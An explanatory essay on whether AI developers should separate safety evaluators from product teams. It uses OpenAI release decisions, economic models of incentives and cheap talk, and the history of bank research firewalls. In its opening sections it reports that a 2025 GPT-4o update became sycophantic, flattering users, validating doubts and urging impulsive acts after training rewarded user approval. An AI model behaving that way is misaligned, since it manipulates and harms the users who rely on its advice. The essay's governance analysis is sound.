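# Information barriers between commercial and safety teams inside AI developers

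## What an information barrier is and what it would separate in an AI company

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that stops two parts of one organisation from sharing specified information or having specified contact. Banks use them to separate the analysts who assess a company's shares from the bankers who want that company's business. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), still uses the older name, "Chinese wall". Under the FCA's *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a firm may withhold information held in one part of its business from staff in another, provided it monitors the arrangement and takes reasonable steps to keep it effective.

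AI developers face a related question about whether to separate the employees who find out whether a model is dangerous from those who sell it. Nobody has run an experiment that settles this, and the question is harder to answer because separation can mean several different things.

### A release decision

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had done well in automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. But some in-house experts who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the fault, and OpenAI had no launch test that would have caught it. Within days of the release it was clear that the model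 had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Simplified a little, this is the decision that any argument about separation has to deal with. A product team has a launch date. An evaluation team has a finding that may or may not mean danger. An executive must choose. (OpenAI did not name the person who chose, or mention a deadline, so those two details belong to the simplified version.)

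The following year, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company this time delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

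The difference between these decisions probably has more to do with whether OpenAI had a threshold to apply than with how careful it was. OpenAI had a written threshold for cyber capability, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a practice of treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule it out. In April 2025, it had neither a written threshold nor such a practice for a model's tone and personality. Neither account involves an information barrier.

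### Who would stand on each side

Commercial teams are the staff responsible for products, sales, growth and revenue. Safety functions are the staff who evaluate models for danger, red-team them, write safety cases and advise on release. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes a similar practice, in which it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

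Evaluators and product managers know different things. An evaluator knows how the model behaved under attack, how hard the testers tried and what they had no time to try. A product manager knows how customers use the model, what the company has promised them and which competitor is about to launch. The two groups' goals are less clearly divided. Product staff want to ship on time, though few of them want to release a model that causes a scandal. Evaluators want more time and want somebody to act on their findings, but they may also own shares in the company whose launch they are delaying. The executive is responsible for both the revenue and the harm, and usually understands the evidence less well than the evaluator does.

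### Four things a wall could mean

The company in the example could block information so that the expert testers write down their verdict without seeing the A/B results or the launch date. They might still have lunch with the product manager and report to the head of product, who might overrule them.

A barrier could instead block contact. Product staff could not call an evaluator about a pending finding, or could do so only with a compliance officer on the line. The launch calendar and user ratings might still be on a dashboard open to everyone. Such a rule stops lobbying but does not restrict access to information. The term "information barrier" covers both rules about information and rules about contact, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they use it.

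Structural independence protects a team's judgement through its reporting line, appointment, pay, budget and job security, whether or not the company also restricts information. An evaluation lead could report to the board and have a salary that product executives can't change, yet still sit among the product engineers and read every forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic adopted a small piece of this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that chooses some of the company's directors, the power to approve the company's selection of external reviewers. This provides independence through appointment and doesn't restrict anyone's access to information.

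Job security is the part of structural independence that gets the least attention until someone is dismissed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal by OpenAI had left former colleagues on its safety staff afraid to speak. They were describing their own case, so this is one side of it. Still, rules about who may read which documents would not address that fear.

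Release authority is the formal power to approve, delay or stop a model's deployment. An evaluation lead could hold a veto over a launch while reporting to the head of product, regularly hearing sales forecasts and earning a bonus that depends on launches. A group can also have the evidence but no veto, as at OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

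Given these distinctions, hiding the A/B results from testers would have done little to improve the GPT-4o launch decision, because the testers were already uneasy. By OpenAI's account, the failure came later, when the company gave their unease less weight than users' approval. Consistent with that account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good, a release rule that doesn't require an information barrier.

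### Which way the barrier faces

A barrier keeps a particular thing from a particular group, and its costs depend on which thing and which group.

Hiding test questions (held-out prompts) from the engineers who train the model protects the accuracy of the test, because they cannot tune the model to questions they never see, even by accident. The evaluators lose nothing, but the engineers learn that the model failed without learning exactly where.

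Hiding sales forecasts from evaluators protects their judgement, and they lose very little by it, because a forecast isn't evidence about whether a model can help somebody break into a power station. But the benefit may be modest. Anyone who works at an AI company knows roughly what a flagship launch is worth, and hiding the forecast doesn't stop a manager from pressing evaluators to finish a report quickly.

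Hiding product data from evaluators, by contrast, takes evidence away from them. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor how models behave in live use, act against misuse and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. The sycophancy episode shows why this information matters. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how much people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An evaluator who did not know this would have had less reason to treat flattery as a danger rather than a matter of taste.

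User data can include both evidence that safety evaluators need and information that puts commercial pressure on them. It can show that people are asking a model about their marriages and medication, but also that they love the new version. In April 2025, users' enthusiasm determined the decision. A company might handle this by giving evaluators usage patterns and complaints from the start, but withholding approval ratings until they have recorded a verdict. This barrier would be much narrower than a ban on product data.

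A barrier can also keep product staff from learning what safety staff know, sometimes for good reason, as with technical details about biological weapons. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive material. However, a product team cannot design around a weakness it does not know about. In finance, staff do not count under the FCA rules as knowing what a wall keeps from them, and a firm that follows the rules gains a defence against certain legal claims, but ignorance among an AI developer's staff does not protect the model's users in a comparable way.

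### Why the line is hard to draw

A bank's research note and its share offering are separate pieces of work. Safety work and product work on a language model are harder to separate, because much of what makes the model safe also shapes the product.

To train a chatbot's behaviour, a developer scores the model's answers to prompts with a set of weighted reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI lists safety alongside correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. For the April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A barrier between the people who set the weight for user approval and the people who set the weight for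 safety would have made that interaction harder to spot.

Refusals are also both a safety measure and a product feature. OpenAI lists training a model to refuse high-risk requests among its possible safeguards against malicious users. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such protections also affect paying customers. OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Whoever decides how cautious the model should be is doing both safety work and product design, so it is not obvious which side of an information barrier that person belongs on. OpenAI described the uneasy testers of April 2025 as experienced model designers, and they were not a separate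 safety team.

Research teams are also hard to place, because they build the model but do not sell it, and they generally want it to succeed. If a company puts them on the safety side of a barrier, evaluators share a side with the people whose work they are judging. If it puts them on the commercial side, evaluators lose easy access to the colleagues who know how the model was trained and where it is likely to be weak. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety and research teams closer together. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relayed a Wired report that the company's safety teams would now answer to a vice president of research and safety, a new post.

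Outsiders can struggle to establish whether a given team exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that neither side disputed that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. They disagreed about whether that arrangement still amounted to a team.

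### The two positions

The case for separation is that commercial pressure distorts judgement. An evaluator whose colleagues are waiting to launch may, without being dishonest, choose narrower tests, interpret an unclear result favourably and stop looking for problems sooner. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that competition reduces the time for adversarial testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that in other high-risk industries, structurally separating the people who assess risk from those who make decisions can keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Most AI developers in that assessment had documented no equivalent, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Goldman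 and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 saying that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

The case against separation is that safety work needs product knowledge. People who know how engineers trained a model, how customers will use it and what will change before launch can test for likely failures and get them fixed while that is still easy. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July 2026 reorganisation on these grounds. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), he said it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have an earlier and more direct role in product and launch decisions.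 Korbak and colleagues also wanted close contact, in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways", but they meant contact among the people closest to the risks and with outside safety organisations, and their letter doesn't ask for closer ties with sales.

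## What economic theory predicts about separating the two jobs

Both positions rest on claims about how people respond to pay, information and power, all of which economists have modeled. None of these models is about AI or was built to study information barriers, so applying them requires working out how a barrier would change their variables. Their predictions also differ, mostly because they assume different problems. An employee may neglect safety work, look for evidence on only one side, report evidence to people who have reason to doubt it, or lack the information to use a veto.

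### One person with two jobs

An engineer who must both improve a product and look for its dangers has limited attention to divide between the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay such a person when it can measure one task much better than the other. In one of their examples, critics argue that paying teachers for test scores will lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

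In the simplest version of the model, effort is equally tiring on either task, so the burden on the engineer depends only on total effort. Suppose that burden is (t1 + t2)²/2, where t1 is effort on the product and t2 is effort on safety. The company's reward is 0.8 for each unit of product work and 0.3 for each unit of safety work. (The numbers are illustrative, and rewards can include promotion and praise.) The burden of a little more effort, per unit, equals the total effort so far, whichever task it goes into. The engineer therefore works only on the product, stopping when total effort reaches 0.8, and does no safety work even though the company rewards it.

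Suppose the company gives the safety work to a second person at the same rate of 0.3. That person has no better-paid task to switch to and works until the cost of further effort reaches 0.3. The company gets 0.8 units of product work, as before, and 0.3 units of safety work.

The company could avoid the problem by paying more for safety, but safety work is hard to measure. A company can count users and revenue much more easily than the disasters an evaluator prevented. In the model, tying pay to an unreliable measure makes part of a worker's income depend on chance. The employer has to compensate a worker who dislikes that risk, which gives it a reason to keep the rate for safety low.

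Paying equally for both tasks is another remedy. At a rate of 0.3 for each, one engineer supplies 0.3 units in total and will divide them however the company asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without a task the employer cannot measure at all. The best contract is then a flat salary, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, assuming that people will do some work willingly without a bonus. So an AI company might get part of the benefit of separation by scrapping launch bonuses for anyone who also does safety work.

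"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) finds that an employer who can divide the work freely should make one person responsible for each task. The employer should also group the hard-to-measure tasks into one job with weaker incentives, even if the two workers start out identical. This comes close to a formal argument for a separate safety team, and it supports a form of structural independence based on separate jobs and pay. It has very little bearing on information barriers, because the two workers could share an office and read each other's documents without changing the result.

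Economic theory does allow for some limits on contact between the two teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers have more reason to restrict what staff do when performance is hard to measure. Their examples include limits on communication that stop employees from spending their time lobbying for decisions that suit them. A rule against product managers phoning evaluators about a pending finding would be one such limit.

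All of this assumes that the two tasks compete for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the pay rates stay the same but the cost is t1²/2 + t2²/2 − t1t2/2, so that work on either task lowers the cost of work on the other. One person doing both jobs now supplies about 1.27 units of product work and 0.93 of safety work, while two specialists still supply 0.8 and 0.3. An engineer who has just trained a model may well find it easier to test than someone new to it would. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model of job design leaves this possibility out, and that employers cannot always split tasks such as producing output and maintaining quality. Setting how readily a chatbot refuses requests seems similarly hard to split.

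### Opposed advocates

Even someone who only evaluates models has to look for both evidence that a model is dangerous and evidence that it is safe enough to release. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an employer might do better to give these two searches to people with opposed interests. Their central assumption is that the employer cannot see how hard anyone searched and can reward people only according to the decision that follows.

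Suppose a company will offer a model to a few trusted customers unless it learns something new. It will withhold the model if it gets only evidence of danger, and release it to everyone if it gets only evidence of safety. If it gets both, they cancel out and it keeps the limited release. Each search takes the searcher 1 unit of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence.

A single evaluator on a flat salary has no reason to search, and a bonus for the limited release would reward doing nothing, so the company has to pay a bonus when the decision changes. One search changes the decision with probability 0.4. Two searches change it only if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search adds only 0.08 to the evaluator's chance of a bonus because a second finding can undo the effect of the first. To make the second search worthwhile, the company must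 offer a bonus of 12.5 units, and it will pay out 6 units on average for 2 units' worth of effort. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would make a second search worthwhile.

The company could instead split the work between two advocates. One searches for evidence of danger and earns a bonus only if the company withholds the model, and the other searches for evidence of safety and earns a bonus only if the company releases it fully. An advocate who searches earns the bonus with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and one who doesn't search never earns it. A bonus of about 4.2 is therefore enough to get each of them to search, and the company pays out 2 units on average, which just covers their effort.

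*Partisan Advocates* extends this approach to contracts that reward the evidence itself, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy. That is plausible for AI companies. Some people take safety jobs because they already fear a catastrophe, so they need less persuading to look for signs of one.

The model supports giving the two teams separate goals, but it gives little support for separating their information. An advocate has a reason to hide evidence that hurts its case, and the main protection is an opponent who can find that evidence. A safety team arguing against release would need the training logs, the usage data and the product team's own test results. If a barrier withheld these, the executive would be hearing from a well-informed product team and a badly informed safety team.

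### Reports that executives cannot check

In the advocates' contest, an executive can recognise good evidence on seeing it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models where advisers may withhold information but cannot lie about it, and models where they can say anything without penalty. AI evaluation involves both kinds of report. A transcript in which a model explains how to attack a power station is evidence that anyone can inspect. "We would have found worse with another month" is a judgement, as was the GPT-4o testers' unease.

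Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of cheap talk. In its best-known version, applied here, the level of danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the safety team knows the number. Management chooses a level of caution and wants it to match the danger. The safety team wants the level to be higher by a small amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the caution chosen and the caution it wanted.

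The team cannot credibly report the exact level of danger. If management believed exact reports, the team would report the danger plus b. Management would expect this and discount the report, which would give the team a reason to exaggerate further. The team can still credibly report broad bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high". When the danger is on the border between two bands, the team must be indifferent between management's responses to the two reports, or it would shift its report. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the resulting condition on the borders, which makes each band 4b wider than the one below it. With N bands, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. All the bands must fit between 0 and 1, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

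| Bias b | Most messages possible | Management's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the caution management chooses and the caution it would choose if it knew the danger. At a bias of 0.25, management learns nothing from the report and acts on what it already believed. The errors at smaller biases are the best case, because it is always also an equilibrium for management to ignore everything the team says.

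The bands also widen as the danger increases. At a bias of 0.05, they run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. A team known to favour caution can be fairly precise when it says a model is safe, because it has no motive to understate the danger. When it says a model is dangerous, management learns only that the danger is in roughly the top half of the scale.

An information barrier could indirectly widen the gap between the safety team's preferences and management's over time. A safety team that hires separately, hears mostly about failures and never meets a customer may come to want much more caution than management does. Management may then treat the team's warnings as routine and learn little from its reports, even though the barrier was meant to protect the team's judgement.

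Closeness to management also has a drawback, because the economic model measures bias against what management wants, which isn't necessarily what is good for the public. An evaluation team that tolerates as much risk as management does will send precise reports to people who may release the AI model anyway.

Later results soften the prediction. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a long two-way conversation can achieve more than a single report when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35. The prediction that a report will be empty at a bias of 0.25 therefore applies only to a single memo, which is a reason to keep the safety team and the executives talking. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, studied several advisers who each observe the truth with a little noise. Full honesty is still impossible in this setting, but a decision-maker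 does well to consult advisers with small, opposite biases. This fits the case for advocates, provided neither has an extreme bias.

In the model in Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the adviser chooses what to learn, learning takes effort, and she passes on everything she learns. Roughly, she would not make the effort to learn details that she would then have to blur. Her bias instead affects what she investigates. An AI company applying this result would worry less about how evaluators word their reports and more about which tests they choose to run.

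Laboratory evidence supports the general direction of these predictions. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports that messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart, although the most informative equilibrium didn't match the results exactly. The table is therefore better used as a rough guide than as a forecast.

### A veto without information

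If management can ignore the safety team's reports, one answer is to give the team authority over releases. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may overrule it. A superior who knows what the options are worth picks the best one, while one who doesn't know approves the proposal for fear of choosing something worse.

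Suppose the superior is a safety team with a veto, and the subordinate is a product team that always knows which plan it wants. On average, the product team's plan gives the safety team 70% of what its own preferred plan would. If the safety team has the facts 90% of the time, its veto raises its expected result from 0.70 to 0.97. If a barrier cuts this to 20% of the time, the veto raises the result only to 0.76. The barrier removes most of the veto's value without changing the safety team's formal power. Deadlines have a similar effect, since Aghion and Tirole show that superiors check more urgent decisions less thoroughly.

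A veto can also create an information barrier. In the model, a subordinate who expects a well-informed superior to overrule them has a reason to keep that superior poorly informed. When their aims differ enough, the subordinate shares less than someone free to decide alone would. Product engineers who used to mention an AI system's odd behaviour to safety staff over lunch might stop once those staff could block their launch.

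Aghion and Tirole note an important exception in a footnote. Suppose that one of the options would be harmful and that the superior would rather do nothing than risk choosing it. An uninformed superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces checkable evidence that rules the harmful option out. In an AI company, this corresponds to a rule that no model ships without a safety case, where missing evidence counts against release. Such a rule gives a veto some force even when the team holding it starts out knowing little, but it requires checkable evidence and staff who know enough to check it.

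In the economic model, formal authority also makes people investigate harder, because nobody can overrule them. A safety team with the final say therefore has more reason to learn about the AI model. But Deimen and Szalay (2017) point out that an expert who makes the decision learns only what matters for the expert's own preferred choice. An expert who has to persuade someone else may gather information that is useful to both, and in the cases they identify, advice works better than letting the expert decide. A safety team that had to convince the board might therefore learn more about customers than one that could simply refuse.

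### Shares in the same company

In the theory discussed so far, the two teams have different interests, or at least could have. But AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, which gives evaluators and salespeople a common stake in the company's value that an information barrier does not remove.

Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of the company's shares, and delaying a launch would reduce their value by 5%, or $100,000. Launching now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, an expected loss of $20,000. An evaluator who considered only their own money would favour launching as long as the chance of disaster was below 5%. The shares give the evaluator some reason to avoid disasters, but the most they can lose on them is $2 million, however many people outside the company get hurt.

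Suppose the sales forecast is now hidden from the evaluator, who considers it equally likely that a delay would cost 1% or 9% of the company's value. The expected cost is still 5%, and so is the threshold at which delay makes financial sense. The barrier helps somewhat, because it stops the evaluator from being most lenient on the most valuable launches. But it also increases the temptation to be lenient on minor ones, and the average pressure is unchanged.

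In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose pay depends strongly enough on profit gives up any private preference and recommends whatever the superior wants. That is the purpose of profit-linked pay in most jobs, but an evaluator's private preference might be the caution the company hired them for.

Shares may do little to make evaluators diligent while still giving them a reason to be lenient. Aghion and Tirole find that when several owners split the returns from a project, each has less reason to put effort into checking it. An employee who owns a five-thousandth of the company does all the tedious work of a careful evaluation but gets only a five-thousandth of the value it protects. Some economists would say that such a small holding doesn't matter, but softening a recommendation takes hardly any effort, and in the example above $100,000 depends on it.

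Shares also complicate the case for advocates, since two people who both gain from a launch are no longer fully opposed. A company could change what safety staff own, for instance by paying them in cash, just as rules for bank analysts cover their pay as well as their contacts with bankers. This would remove a conflict of interest that restricting information cannot. But if executives keep their shares while evaluators give theirs up, the two groups' aims diverge, and the cheap-talk model predicts that executives will learn less from the evaluators' reports. The company would then have more need of evidence that executives can check, or of a board that will act on a warning its managers would rather discount.

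### How large the effects are

Given its assumptions, theory predicts the direction of each of these forces but not its strength. If a barrier doubled a safety team's bias from 0.01 to 0.02, the maximum number of messages would fall from seven to five, which most companies could probably tolerate. If it raised the bias to 0.25, the team's reports would convey no information. No one has measured this bias for a safety team, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Much the same is true of how much product and safety work compete for an engineer's attention and how often a team behind a barrier would still have the facts it needs.

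Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this limit, describing their account of job design as addressing a "very limited question" about incentives. Aghion and Tirole suggest that researchers could find out who holds real authority in an organisation by using questionnaires, finding out whose favour people seek, or counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count needs a correction because people who expect a refusal often don't make the proposal.

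## What happened when banks separated research from investment banking

Economists have measured some of these effects in banks. A bank's analysts rate companies' shares ("buy", "hold" or "sell"), while its investment bankers earn fees by helping those same companies sell shares or merge, so an honest "sell" rating can lose the bank a client. In the early 2000s, American regulators made banks separate the two groups. Researchers could compare ratings from before and after because commercial databases record them. Bias fell sharply at the banks that the regulators had punished, but it is much less clear that the separation caused this or that the ratings became more useful.

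### Two barriers with one name

A banker advising on a merger may know that one company is about to buy another. A trader at the same bank who learned this could buy the target's shares cheaply and profit when the news came out. Banks therefore keep such secrets from traders. They also restrict bankers' dealings with analysts, but for a different reason, which is to stop bankers from distorting the analysts' opinions.

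The barrier around analysts is a closer model for AI safety work than the barrier around traders. An AI company has good reason to fear that someone who wants a launch will influence an evaluator's verdict, but evaluators are unlikely to misuse a sales forecast. The barrier around traders is more like the narrower measures an AI company might take to protect a particular secret, such as hiding test questions from the engineers who train the model. It also shows how much work it takes to keep a secret inside a company whose staff need to talk to each other.

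### How a bank keeps a secret

The barrier around traders is based on a 1988 law and what is now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires every registered broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself or for customers) to maintain and enforce written procedures against the misuse of important non-public information. Congress left the details open. NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, then the industry's two main self-regulators, set out the minimum in a joint memo (NASD, 1991).

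When a company hires a bank to plan a secret takeover, the banker reports the deal to the control room, a compliance group that keeps track of inside information. The control room then decides whether the information is important enough to put the company on a monitoring list, according to *Broker Dealer Concepts Information Barriers at Broker Dealers*, the law firm Proskauer's summary of inspections at 19 firms.

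The first such list is usually the watch list. The bank can generally keep trading the company's shares, but compliance staff examine those trades closely. Few employees see the list, presumably because they could infer from a name on it that something was happening. The bank does circulate the restricted list to staff. This list limits or bans trading by the bank and its employees, along with certain trades that the bank has recommended to customers. For both lists, the bank records when it added and removed each company and names a person who can explain why, but it doesn't have to write down the reason.

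A banker working on a deal may need an analyst's knowledge of the target's industry, but asking for it could give the deal away. The banker can try to phrase the request so that it reveals nothing. If that isn't possible, the bank brings the analyst "over the wall", and someone promptly tells the compliance or legal department. The bank logs the analyst's name and department, the date, the company concerned and who asked for the crossing. It then monitors the analyst as a temporary member of the banking department.

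Safety evaluators would face the same difficulty. An evaluator who asks the product team how many customers use a model to plan laboratory work hints, by asking, at the danger under investigation. A logged crossing of the barrier would let the evaluator ask the question properly and would record who knew about the finding before the release decision.

Banks also give sensitive departments separate offices and record systems. They review employees' trades and have staff sign a statement at least once confirming that they understand the rules. NASD's memo is mostly about keeping records. It relays the view of officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that a bank should be able to reconstruct what it did.

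### How regulators protected analysts from bankers

At one point around 2000, analysts at investment banks and brokers were issuing 35 "buy" ratings for every "sell". That figure comes from a study by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, one of ten reviewed in *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Investigators alleged that bankers influenced analysts' pay by evaluating their performance, and that analysts joined sales meetings in which bankers implicitly promised a potential client favourable research.

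Ten firms settled with federal and state authorities in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004, under the Global Research Analyst Settlement. The first ten together agreed to pay more than $1.4 billion, including penalties. The firms also had to physically separate their research and investment banking departments and stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue or bankers' opinions. The settlement barred bankers from any role in deciding which companies analysts covered, and barred analysts from helping to win banking business. Firewalls allowed analysts and bankers to communicate only in specified circumstances.

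A lawyer or compliance officer had to chaperone many of the permitted conversations. The banks eventually complained that the contact rules prohibited harmless behaviour. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), they told the SEC that a banker couldn't ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's management, or tell an analyst that an investor wanted to talk.

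A separate set of rules, now Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), applies across the industry. FINRA took over the work of NASD and the exchange's regulatory arm in 2007. The rule puts less weight on contact and more on who has power over the analyst. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) sets out the requirements, which affect research at almost every stage.

Senior managers with no role in banking set the research department's budget. Research managers decide which companies to cover, although bankers may tell them what interests customers. Bankers may not see an analyst's draft. The company being assessed may check facts in parts of the draft, but those parts must not include the summary, rating or price target. If the analyst wants to change the rating after this check, compliance staff must receive a written justification and approve the change in writing.

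After a bank helps sell a company's shares to the public for the first time, it must wait at least ten days before publishing research on that company. A committee that reports to the board and includes no bankers reviews analysts' pay. It considers the quality of their research and records its reasons. No employee may retaliate against an analyst, or threaten to, because a report hurt the bank's business.

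Most of these provisions are forms of structural independence. Even the rule's section on "information barriers" calls for barriers "or other institutional safeguards" to insulate analysts from review, pressure or oversight by people who might be biased, and has little to do with information. FINRA added that firms following the rest of the rule should in effect comply with this section too. Analysts may still hear what bankers tell investors by watching a live webcast of the presentation, provided they watch from somewhere else, such as another room in the same building.

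AI companies could copy the fact-checking procedure almost unchanged. Product engineers, without seeing the verdict, could confirm which version of a model the evaluators tested and whether the test ran properly. If the verdict changed afterward, there would be a written explanation.

### Which rules survive in December 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act | All registered broker-dealers | In force |
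| Conduct terms of the Global Settlement | The 12 firms that settled, several of which have since merged or closed | Ended |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Broker-dealers that publish research on shares, with some exemptions for firms that do little banking | In force, under review |

The original judgments allowed later rules to replace the settlement's terms, and a court removed some of those terms in 2010. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the rest, in part because Rule 2241 now existed, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The federal court in New York has since approved the change.

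Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the decision might corrupt analysts again, and stressed the loss of chaperoning. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that the settlement had bound only a handful of firms, while FINRA's rules also apply to more than 250 others. Firms can still use chaperones where they see a need.

Both men cited a 2014 episode in which analysts at several banks improperly tried to win work on a proposed share offering. Some of those banks were under the settlement and at least one was not. Cook concluded that the settlement had failed to prevent the conduct and that FINRA could punish it without the settlement. He is right about both, but FINRA's own rules hadn't prevented the conduct either.

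FINRA may now loosen Rule 2241. In *Form Meets Function* (2025), SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, asked for revisions to the rule. In its October 2026 policy agenda, FINRA listed a plan to "streamline" the research rules as far as the law allows, and said it was still gathering views. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits these changes because it requires some separation between research and banking.

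Cook's argument depends on the industry rules being enough without the settlement. The most directly relevant study suggests they are not, though it covers an earlier version of those rules.

### Which analysts changed their ratings

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared affiliated analysts, whose firm had recently helped the company under review sell shares, with unaffiliated analysts, whose firm had not. Before the reforms (November 2000 to August 2002), affiliated analysts were more likely to recommend buying. Afterwards (September 2002 to December 2004), that difference largely disappeared.

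After the reforms, affiliated analysts were still less willing than others to rate a stock "hold" or "sell". Wang, Kadan and their co-authors reported in an earlier draft of the study that analysts in general avoided pessimism about companies that had recently issued shares, and that affiliated analysts avoided it even more. The reforms seem to have reduced unearned praise more than they reduced reluctance to criticise. An AI company would need to watch for the same pattern, because an evaluator who stops calling doubtful models "safe" may still hesitate to call a model dangerous.

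In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) used data from 1998 to 2009 to test whether the settlement did more than the industry rules. They counted a rating as optimistic only if it was more positive than the median rating from all analysts covering the same shares. They also defined affiliation more broadly than earlier researchers, including bond sales and merger advice as well as share offerings.

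The authors measured how much more optimistic affiliated analysts were than unaffiliated ones, before and after the settlement, and compared the change at the 12 sanctioned banks with the change at other banks. In a post under the same title, Larocque reported that the bias at sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%. The bias remained strong at the other banks. If affiliated analysts had been rating companies 0.30 points too high on a five-point scale (an invented figure), an 81% fall would leave them about 0.06 points too high.

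Those other banks were also subject to the new industry rules, including the ban on bankers supervising analysts, so the authors judged the rules "largely ineffective" at large banks outside the settlement. Their data end six years before FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which closed some gaps, so they don't show that Rule 2241 fails. But Rule 2241 kept the core of the earlier rules, so Cook's confidence in it needs newer evidence.

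Staff turnover accounts for part of the change at the sanctioned banks. The bias that remained after 2003 came from analysts hired before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and by the end of the period it was gone. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased. A firewall applies equally to everyone, so if blocking contact had been enough, the older analysts at the sanctioned banks should have lost their bias at about the time the unbiased replacements arrived. Larocque suggests a shift in culture, hiring or training, though older analysts may also have had friendships with bankers and clients that no firewall could undo.

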